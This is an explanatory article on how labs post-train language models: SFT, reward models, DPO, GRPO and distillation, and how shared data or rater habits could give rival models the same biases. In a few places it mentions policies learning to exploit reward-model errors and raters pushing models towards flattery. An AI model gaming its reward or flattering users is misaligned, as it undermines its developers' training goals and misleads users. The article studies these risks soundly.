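# Shared post-training methods and human-data vendors across AI labs

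## What is post-training, and what could labs have in common in it?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Its developer first trains it on a very large general corpus, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and solves problems. Competing labs' post-training recipes (the sequence of stages, with the data, algorithms and sources of reward for each) have a good deal in common. Some labs train on the same public datasets, and some also buy human judgements, example answers or training tasks from the same data vendors.

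This overlap could give models from rival labs the same faults. A shared bias is a tendency, found in the data or models of several labs, to reward the same irrelevant feature. The standard example is length, where an answer is preferred because it is longer rather than better. Following one model through its training shows where such a bias could enter.

### Imitation, then comparison

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has not been through post-training, named George W. Bush, then continued with governors, executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, also named Bush, but it treated the words as a question, adding only the dates of his two terms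 before it stopped.

Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example of post-training because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published its data and its scores after every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. As in pretraining, the model predicts the next token and training adjusts its parameters to make the right token more probable, but the text now consists of requests with good answers. Ai2 used about 2.15 million prompts, and replaced older answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. SFT mostly changes the form of the model's output, so that the model replies to a request instead of continuing the text.

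The next stage needs comparisons from raters, people who compare, score or write answers for training. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct version to imitate. A preference dataset consists of many such choices, stored with their prompts.

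A small group of people can make these choices. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later labs, relied on about 40 mostly English-speaking labelers, according to Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*. Those labelers preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, though OpenAI's researchers conceded that the group did not represent everyone the model would affect. For Olmo, Ai2 got the preferences from models. In one set of pairs, it took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B, a model from China's Alibaba, and the rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. In another set, a GPT model judged the answers.

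### The reward model

InstructGPT's developers next trained a reward model, which gives any answer a score. A common way to build one is to take a language model, remove its final output layer and put in a layer that yields a single number. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

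Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Liu and colleagues stress that only the gaps between rewards matter, because adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves every probability unchanged.

Now suppose that raters see many pairs of equally good answers and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The best fit sets the formula equal to 0.6, which gives

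> rA − rB = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

The reward model now scores the longer answer 0.405 higher, even though the extra length added nothing. Different patterns of rater behaviour can produce this same gap. Every rater may lean slightly towards long answers, or six in ten may always pick the longer answer and four in ten always the shorter. An answer that is slightly better, and wins 60% of its comparisons on merit, also scores 0.405 higher. The standard formula assumes that all raters choose in the same way, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring the differences between them can distort the estimated rewards.

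### Training against the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model, now called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that maximizes the score alone may drift into answers that exploit its errors. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

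> maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the policy, and π₀ is the model it started from, typically the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when the two are the same. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, and lowering it lets the policy fit the reward model more closely, including the reward model's mistakes.

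This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Everything in r, including the bonus for length, therefore affects the policy, and a β below 1 amplifies the raters' original preferences.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs this solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the policy:

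> r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes their difference. The remaining expression contains only the policy, the starting model and the raters' choices. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or new answers to score during training. It still assumes that one number per answer explains people's choices. Ai2 used DPO for Olmo, with about 260,000 prompts.

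### Rewards from a program

Olmo's last stage was mainly verifiable-reward RL (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. For mathematics, the program compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests, and for instructions with exact constraints, it checks whether the answer meets them. Ai2 trained with a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, and dropped the KL penalty. The stage also included general chat, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, so another language model, Qwen3 32B, scored answers between 0 and 1. The stage therefore still relied partly on learned preferences, which verifiable rewards are meant to avoid.

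| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Exact instructions (IFBench) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Chat, as judged by a model (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sums up the stages by saying that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and verifiable rewards teach judgment. The scores fit this only loosely. Preference tuning raised the chat score more than the other stages did, as one would expect, but it also nearly tripled the mathematics score. The RL stage then reversed about a third of the chat gain. The general knowledge score hardly changed.

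Researchers disagree about how deep these changes go. One influential view is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge before post-training, which only teaches it how to present what it knows. Lambert thinks this view is badly out of date, because reinforcement learning now draws long reasoning out of base models and uses a growing share of the computing power. A rise from 8 to 58 in competition mathematics is also hard to attribute to presentation.

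The base model still limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, because training with an all-or-nothing reward reinforces what the model already does. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B already produced it 3.5% of the time, and training raised that to 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B went from about 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced it, so it earned no reward and learned nothing. Giving partial credit for near misses raised Qwen3-1.7B to almost 50%, so the limit also depends on the reward.

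Not every recipe has these stages in this order. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely run the RLHF pipeline as a single pass. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without training a reward model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on models that went through SFT after reinforcement learning.

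### How a rater's habit could reach a released model

Put together, the stages form a chain:

> rater → preference dataset → reward model → policy → released model

A rater who is short of time picks the answer that looks more thorough. The dataset records the choice but not the reason. Because length predicts these choices, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then learns to write more, and the lab releases it. But the habit can disappear at any step. The lab may filter the data, the reward model may fit the pattern poorly, a high β may limit how far the policy changes, or a later training stage may remove the habit. With DPO, the policy learns from the choices directly, without a separate reward model. The habit can also start with a machine rater, as it did for Olmo.

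In Olmo's unfiltered preference pairs, the preferred answer was often much longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs, the difference exceeded roughly 540 to 560 tokens, depending on how Ai2 had made them. Ettinger and colleagues explain that models tuned on such data learn to write longer answers as well as better ones. So they removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, and the model's answers became substantially shorter.

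A small amount of data may be enough to change a model's behavior. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared models fine-tuned on the same data with and without 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a news text was written by a person or an AI. Adding these judgements made the model better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgements of chat messages now tended to be backwards. A small dataset that several labs reuse could therefore matter more than its size suggests, and could have side effects even if it is carefully labelled.

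### Four things two labs could share

Two labs whose models have the same bias might have any of these in common:

- An algorithm. It need not contain any view about answers to favor some of them. Ettinger and colleagues changed how their version of GRPO averages over tokens because averaging within each answer first, as the original does, introduces a length bias of its own.
- A dataset. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe an Amazon model whose entire SFT data came from 17 public datasets, as released. Some of those contain answers that the models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had written. Ai2 used the same two models to write reasoning examples for the checkpoint from which Olmo 3.1 Instruct started. Amazon and Ai2 thus trained on the output of the same two models without having to exchange anything.
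- A vendor or its workers. Two labs can order separate datasets, with different prompts, and still get choices from the same people, working under similar instructions and the same pressure of time.
- Ordinary human taste. Raters who have no employer, instructions or prompts in common may still like the same things. A lab that changes its supplier would not escape this.

Labs that share a dataset of human choices also share the people who made them, and those people bring ordinary human taste with them. But labs can share workers without sharing a dataset, and can share taste without sharing either. The base model is another possible source of similarity. Amazon's model and INTELLECT-3, from another developer, both start from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and the film quotation experiment suggests that a shared base model can give models traits in common.

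Suppose two labs release models that both favor long answers. A shared algorithm, dataset or vendor would explain this, and so would a widespread human preference for long answers. The similarity alone therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Inspecting the reward models wouldn't settle it either, because a gap of 0.405 looks the same whether it came from one vendor's staff or from two unrelated groups of people. Several causes may also operate at once, in different proportions at each lab.

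Telling these causes apart takes a comparison that changes only one thing, such as using the same pairs with a different algorithm, or the same prompts and instructions with raters from another vendor. Ai2's length filter was a test of this kind. It changed the pairs and the answers got shorter, so the pairs were at least part of the cause in that model. The test doesn't explain how the bias toward long answers got into the data, because a filter works equally well whoever put it there. If raters with no vendor in common showed the same bias, that would prove that ordinary taste can produce it, but not that it did so at any particular lab.

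## How alike are the labs' published recipes?

The labs' published recipes are very similar in their stages and fairly similar in their algorithms. They differ more in their data, although labs often train on outputs from one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written their own rules for how a model should behave. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from labs that release their models' weights.

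### From InstructGPT to Tülu 3

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's human labelers wrote example answers for SFT and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI then trained the policy against a reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta kept the human comparisons but dropped PPO. In each of six rounds, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best ones for SFT, and DPO followed. According to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025), the post-training data for the 8B version of Llama 3.1 contained more than 25 million examples.

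Ai2 released Tülu 3 later in 2024, with its data and code. Ai2 started from Llama 3.1 base models and ran SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, a term the project introduced. GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the preferred answers for DPO, and the RLVR stage combined PPO with program checks. Ai2 kept the same three stages for Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used Olmo 2's data to test whether one can tell what a model trained on.

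### The recipes of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek alternated between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning to train R1, the model that made reinforcement learning for reasoning famous. According to Verma, it began with SFT on a small set of long worked solutions, ran reinforcement learning, used the resulting model's best outputs for a second round of SFT, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Alibaba also started Qwen3 on long worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It then merged the model's reasoning and quick-answer modes and finished with general reinforcement learning. Verma's summary, "Different labs, different names, same skeleton", is fair as an outline, though Mistral trained Magistral Medium (2025) to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions from another reasoning model.

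Alibaba has disclosed less since Qwen3. The Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) is about architecture and pretraining, and the newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists Qwen3.8-Max's training data and methods as undisclosed. Alibaba Cloud does report that Qwen3.7 was trained on a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks than its predecessors. Qwen3 therefore remains the better guide to Alibaba's full sequence of training stages.

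DeepSeek and NVIDIA describe their newer recipes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The table's Moonshot entry combines two models because accounts of Kimi K2 explain the rewards and accounts of Kimi K3 explain the final stage.

| Recipe | SFT data | Preference method | Source of reward | RL algorithm | Teacher models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Labelers' answers | Human rankings | Reward model | PPO | None |
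| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | The model's own best answers, plus human and synthetic data | Human choices, DPO | Reward model, to pick SFT answers | None | None for the largest model |
| Tülu 3 (Ai2, 2024) | Public and synthetic data | GPT-4o's choices, DPO | Program checks | PPO | GPT-4o |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | Long worked solutions | Reward model in the last stage | Program checks, reward models | GRPO | Larger Qwen3 models, for the small ones |
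| Olmo 3.1 Instruct (Ai2, 2025) | Answers from GPT-4.1 and other models | Pairs made with models, DPO | Program checks, Qwen3 32B as judge | GRPO variant | GPT-4.1, Qwen3 32B and others |
| Ministral 3, reasoning (Mistral, 2026) | Worked solutions | Online DPO | Program checks, rubrics | GRPO | Larger Mistral models |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Separate examples for each domain | Rubrics, few human labels | Program checks, the model as its own judge | GRPO | More than ten DeepSeek specialists |
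| Kimi K2 and K3 (Moonshot, 2025–2026) | Simulated tool use (K2) | Self-critique with rubrics (K2) | Program checks, self-critique (K2) | Moonshot's own (K2) | Nine Moonshot specialists (K3) |
| Rufus-Air (Amazon, 2026) | 17 public datasets | Public reward model | Program checks, judges, reward model | GSPO, GRPO | Rival models, mostly through public data |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (NVIDIA, 2026) | Answers from Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and others | New preference data, reward model | Program checks, judges, reward model | GRPO | Rival models, then NVIDIA specialists |

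The recipes are most alike in their choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. Most since 2025 use GRPO or a close relative such as GSPO, which adjusts whole answers rather than single tokens. The recipes differ much more in how they train on preferences. Alibaba and NVIDIA both used DPO in 2024, but Qwen3 and Nemotron 3.5 don't use it, and neither do DeepSeek-V4 and Rufus-Air. Chang and colleagues explain that Amazon wanted the reward to act on the policy's own answers, which a fixed set of preference pairs doesn't allow. Mistral kept DPO but addressed the same problem by drawing new pairs from the current model. JD.com still runs SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, according to *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026).

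The labs also disagree about how to judge answers that no program can check. For Mellum2, JetBrains used only prompts whose answers a program can check, because it feared that a reward model's noise would drown out the useful signal (*Mellum2 Technical Report*). DeepSeek gave up reward models that output a single number. For V4, the policy itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this works with very few human annotations. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint stage of reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments, and *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) covers its mix of program checks and self-critique. NVIDIA, by contrast, collected new preference data and trained a reward model that compares every answer with one from Google's Gemma 4 31B.

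These choices affect where a bias could come from. In Nemotron, a bias toward long answers could come from the preference data, while in DeepSeek-V4 it would more likely come from the rubrics or from the model's own tendencies when it judges answers.

### Learning from a teacher's scores

The largest recent change to the list of stages is on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student model imitates text that a teacher model wrote. The student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher's text doesn't contain them. Reinforcement learning does use the student's own answers, but it often gives only one reward for thousands of tokens. On-policy distillation has the student write the answer and the teacher score every token of it. In NVIDIA's version, the signal for each token is

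> A = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 20%. If the teacher gives it 40%, A is about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, A is about −1.39, and training makes it less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, A is zero. This step uses only the teacher's probabilities, so it needs no reward model or answer checker.

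Labs use the method to merge specialists. DeepSeek trained separate models for mathematics, coding and other domains, each with SFT and then GRPO, and distilled more than ten of them into V4. This replaced the stage in which its previous model had learned everything together by reinforcement learning. The objective is a weighted sum over the specialists:

> minimize w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ · KL(π ‖ π₂) + …

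Here π is the student, π₁ and π₂ are specialists, and the weights reflect how much each specialist matters. In practice, the student draws mainly on the specialist in each prompt's subject.

The labs run this stage differently. NVIDIA scores only the token the student chose. DeepSeek found that this shortcut makes the updates noisy and often destabilizes training, so it compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. NVIDIA stabilized its second round of distillation by replacing the teacher with a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student. The signal then cannot fall below ln 0.8, or about −0.22, however low the teacher's probability for a token is.

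Alibaba used distillation with one teacher for the small Qwen3 models in 2025, and reported better results than reinforcement learning at about a tenth of the computing time. Xiaomi introduced its version with several teachers in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* in January 2026. By July, DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Moonshot were also using several teachers, and NVIDIA had redesigned its pipeline around the method for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Moonshot trained nine specialists for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The independent research notes *Kimi K3* describe the same sequence of SFT, specialist training and distillation.

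Each of these labs trained its own specialists, so they share this stage but not a teacher. But the stage gives preferences another way to influence the final model. NVIDIA sent 20% of the prompts in its first round, and 30% in its second, to a specialist that had learned from preference data. If that specialist writes at needless length, the student can learn the habit from the specialist's probabilities without being trained against the reward model.

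### Rufus-Air, a recipe from public parts

Amazon's Rufus-Air shows that a lab can now assemble much of its recipe from other organizations' work. Amazon took the base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and the core of its training software from the Chinese company Z.ai. It commissioned no new human judgements. After SFT on 9 million public examples, Amazon ran seven stages of reinforcement learning: reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, coding agents, web search and RLHF. Chang and colleagues put the rewards that are hardest to game near the beginning and the learned reward model at the end, where the policy would have the least time to exploit the reward model's errors.

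Amazon used rivals' models for much of its data preparation. It had OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B attempt the reasoning and coding problems, and dropped those the model never solved. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B combined single instructions into sets of up to six and wrote the programs that check them. For longer conversations, one model played a difficult user, and Amazon rotated several open-weight models through the assistant role so that the data wouldn't lean towards one model's style.

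The RLHF stage used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model built on an Alibaba model. Amazon considered three public preference datasets for prompts. HelpSteer3 had more varied tasks, but the reward model couldn't score answers to them reliably, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Amazon chose 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. The policy generated new answers, the Skywork model scored them, a penalty lowered the scores of overlong answers, and GRPO updated the policy.

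Amazon didn't train on the human choices in HH-RLHF. Anthropic's raters influenced the questions in this stage, but the judgements came from the Skywork model and whatever preferences had shaped it. A list of datasets wouldn't show this difference. The stage raised Rufus-Air's win rate, as judged by another language model, from 83% to 89% on hard chat prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing.

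Bhaskar and colleagues, at Princeton, had built a smaller recipe from similar parts a year earlier. They used an older Skywork reward model and 7,500 prompts from the Tülu 3 data, and they trained their best models with GRPO. They generated the SFT examples with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two groups used different Skywork models, but a flaw shared by both models could have affected both recipes.

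### What the closed labs disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their recent flagship models to fill a row of the table. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), a safety report issued with the model, attributes the model's reasoning to large-scale reinforcement learning and lists broad kinds of data, including public, licensed and in-house sets. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 (2025) lists human feedback, training on written principles and training in character traits. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) gives somewhat more detail. It names SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as the stages, with rewards from both verifiable checks and generative models.

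All three descriptions fit the common outline, but they omit the details needed to compare recipes closely, such as the preference data, reward models and vendors. The evidence for convergence therefore comes mainly from open-weight labs. This probably makes the industry's recipes look more alike than they are, because the labs that publish their methods can most easily build on one another's.

Open weights don't guarantee an open recipe either. Chang and colleagues complain that accounts of post-training often read more like a system card than a set of instructions. Among the open models that Shi and colleagues considered, only Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 came with complete access to the data from every stage of training. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses Olmo 3 rather than Qwen3 to examine how each stage affects factual accuracy, because Alibaba hadn't released Qwen3's data mixture or its checkpoint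 after SFT.

### Rules written by the lab

The closed labs are more open about the behavior they want, and here their methods differ clearly. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers according to a short list of written principles, then trained it on the rewritten versions. Next, a model used a principle to choose the less harmful of two answers, and these choices replaced tens of thousands of human judgements about harm. Anthropic then trained a reward model on the model's choices together with human choices about helpfulness.

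OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in 2024, teaches the model the rules themselves. A model first receives a request with the relevant safety policy and reasons about how the policy applies. A second model, which can also see the policy, grades the results. OpenAI keeps the good examples, deletes the policy from the prompts and uses what remains for supervised fine-tuning, so the model has to learn to recall the rules. Reinforcement learning follows, and the grader can still see the policy. In the original constitutional method, by contrast, the model being trained learns the principles only through the rewritten answers and the choices between answers.

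OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out which instructions take priority when they conflict, with OpenAI's above developers' and developers' above users'. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 gives more space to explaining reasons, has few absolute prohibitions and mostly relies on Claude's judgement. Both companies want their models to be honest and helpful, and to refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction.

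These differences may matter in practice. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values. The models' responses diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers designed the requests to provoke conflict, so the count doesn't measure how often the models differ in ordinary use. Models trained under different rules can also share a bias. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents both tell the model not to flatter users, but raters who like flattery could push both models towards it.

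### What a shared outline leaves open

Models that share a base can produce widely different results after broadly similar training stages. Chang and colleagues ran their own tests on three such models: Rufus-Air, Z.ai's official GLM-4.5-Air and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3. Each developer had used SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

| | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
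| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Exact instructions (IFBench) | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
| Telecom customer service (Tau2) | 93.0 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 53.0 | 60.3 | 45.4 |

The models' scores are close in mathematics but far apart in following exact instructions. Amazon devoted a whole training stage to this skill, with 14,000 prompts built around constraints that a program can check. Its model scored 57.8 on the instruction test before any reinforcement learning, so the choice of SFT data explains a large part of the gap.

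Other experiments also suggest that the contents of a stage matter more than its name. *Stick to What You Know* trained the Olmo 3 7B base model on answers rewritten to match what the model already knew. After SFT alone, a larger share of the model's claims was supported than at any of Ai2's own checkpoints, including the one also trained with DPO and RLVR. Bhaskar and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering chat prompts helped with DPO, PPO and GRPO. GRPO did best, but the quality of the reward model and the choice of prompts also made a clear difference.

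Their results are mixed on whether a common recipe makes different models more alike. After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 11.5 on chat tests, compared with 18.8 for Qwen2.5 7B. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama led slightly, 35.4 to 34.7. When they started from the two companies' finished assistants instead, Qwen led by about 2 points before the training and Llama led by about 5 after it.

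NVIDIA, Amazon and DeepSeek all run reinforcement learning after SFT, using GRPO or a close variant of it, but they push the length of a model's reasoning in different directions. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA threw out worked solutions shorter than 5,000 tokens because it wanted examples of sustained reasoning. In its reasoning stage, Amazon penalized correct solutions that were longer than the shortest correct one in the same group. DeepSeek set a different length penalty for each of V4's reasoning modes.

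## How does GRPO work, and how did it spread after DeepSeek-R1?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. It needs one fewer large network than PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. After DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, labs in China, Europe and the United States adopted it, and many have since changed parts of the formula.

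### What PPO's value model does

Algorithms such as PPO work with the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, the expected reward. This lets them reinforce a correct solution strongly when the model solves the problem only 5% of the time, and weakly when it already solves it 95% of the time.

PPO gets this expectation from a value model, a second neural network that reads an unfinished answer and predicts the final reward. Suppose it predicts 0.6 halfway through a solution, and the finished solution is correct and earns a reward of 1. In the simplest version of PPO, the next token has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The prediction changes from token to token, so PPO can give more credit to a step that fixes a failing solution than to the routine steps around it.

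*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, notes that the value model is usually about as large as the policy, so the lab has to train and store two large networks. The value model is also hard to train because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, yet it must learn accurate predictions for all the earlier ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that long reasoning makes this worse. A model may later discard what it wrote first, so an unfinished answer is a poor guide to the final reward.

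### How GRPO replaces it

GRPO estimates the baseline by sampling. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, each answer receives a reward R, and the advantage of answer i is

> Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one answer were correct, it would get +2.65 and the other seven would each get −0.38. If all eight were correct or all eight were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

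GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so unlike a good value model, it can't pick out the step that mattered. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too.

GRPO also limits how far one round of updates can move each token's probability, using a rule it took from PPO. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The objective is

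> maximize the average of min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at 10% probability gets no further push upward once it reaches 12% in a correct answer, or downward once it reaches 8% in a wrong one. The last term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. GRPO subtracts it from the objective as a whole, while PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at every token. Guo and colleagues suggest that PPO's penalties may discourage long answers because they add up over an answer.

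DeepSeek made little use of the clipping. For DeepSeekMath, it made only one update per batch of answers, so ρ was always 1. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, it set ε to 10, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold before the upper limit applied, and the lower limit never applied. Guo and colleagues explain that a low ε cuts off the learning signal for many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

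### From DeepSeekMath to R1

In February 2024, DeepSeek reported using GRPO to train DeepSeekMath, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers to each. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH. The rewards came from a learned reward model, not a program. GRPO works with either, as Bhaskar and colleagues later showed by using it with a preference-based reward model for chat. We therefore can't tell from a lab's use of GRPO whether human or machine preferences shaped its rewards.

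OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without naming its reinforcement learning algorithm. That November, Ai2's Tülu 3 used PPO with rewards based on program checks. In January 2025, DeepSeek combined GRPO with the same kind of reward on a far larger model.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which skipped supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues gave the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base a short template that asked for reasoning first and an answer second. Separate rules rewarded correct answers and the right format. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Every 400 steps, the researchers replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy, so the penalty didn't tie R1-Zero to its starting point. They avoided neural reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies learn to exploit such models in large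 runs.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew longer throughout training, and the model checked and revised its work more often. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese.

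DeepSeek added the supervised stages and a second round of reinforcement learning to make R1. R1's AIME score of 79.8% was barely higher than R1-Zero's, and its score on graduate-level science questions was lower, at 71.5% compared with 75.8%. The large gain was in chat, where the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 87.6% for R1. The last stage contributed about 25 points of that gain.

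R1 is best known for program-checked rewards, but that stage relied partly on learned preferences, which gave the model much of its appeal as a chatbot. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged. To reduce length bias, it kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

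Moonshot published Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1. Moonshot trained it with a different algorithm, based on mirror descent, but also dropped the value model and compared each reward with the average for its prompt. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) reports that Moonshot kept this objective for Kimi K2. GRPO's exact formula was evidently not the only way to do without a value model.

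PPO could also have worked. Guo and colleagues compared the two algorithms on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the coefficient that most open-source software uses by default, which makes training rely partly on the value model's intermediate predictions. It came close to GRPO when they changed that coefficient so that the final reward counted in full and the value model supplied only the baseline. GRPO's main advantages were lower computing costs and less tuning.

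### How other labs took it up

Academic groups began reproducing R1-Zero within weeks of its release. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several attempts from early 2025, which used various algorithms and mostly started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The paper's model, Oat-Zero-7B, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs, which a university could afford. By September 2025, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face was describing efforts to apply R1's methods to existing models and to subjects beyond mathematics and coding (Gibney, 2025, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

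Larger labs adopted GRPO or a modified version of it over the same period:

| Date | Model | Developer | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek, China | GRPO |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | GRPO |
| March 2025 | Oat-Zero-7B | Sea AI Lab, Singapore | Dr. GRPO |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba, China | GRPO |
| June 2025 | Magistral | Mistral, France | Modified GRPO |
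| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax, China | CISPO |
| Late 2025 | Olmo 3.1 | Ai2, United States | Modified GRPO |
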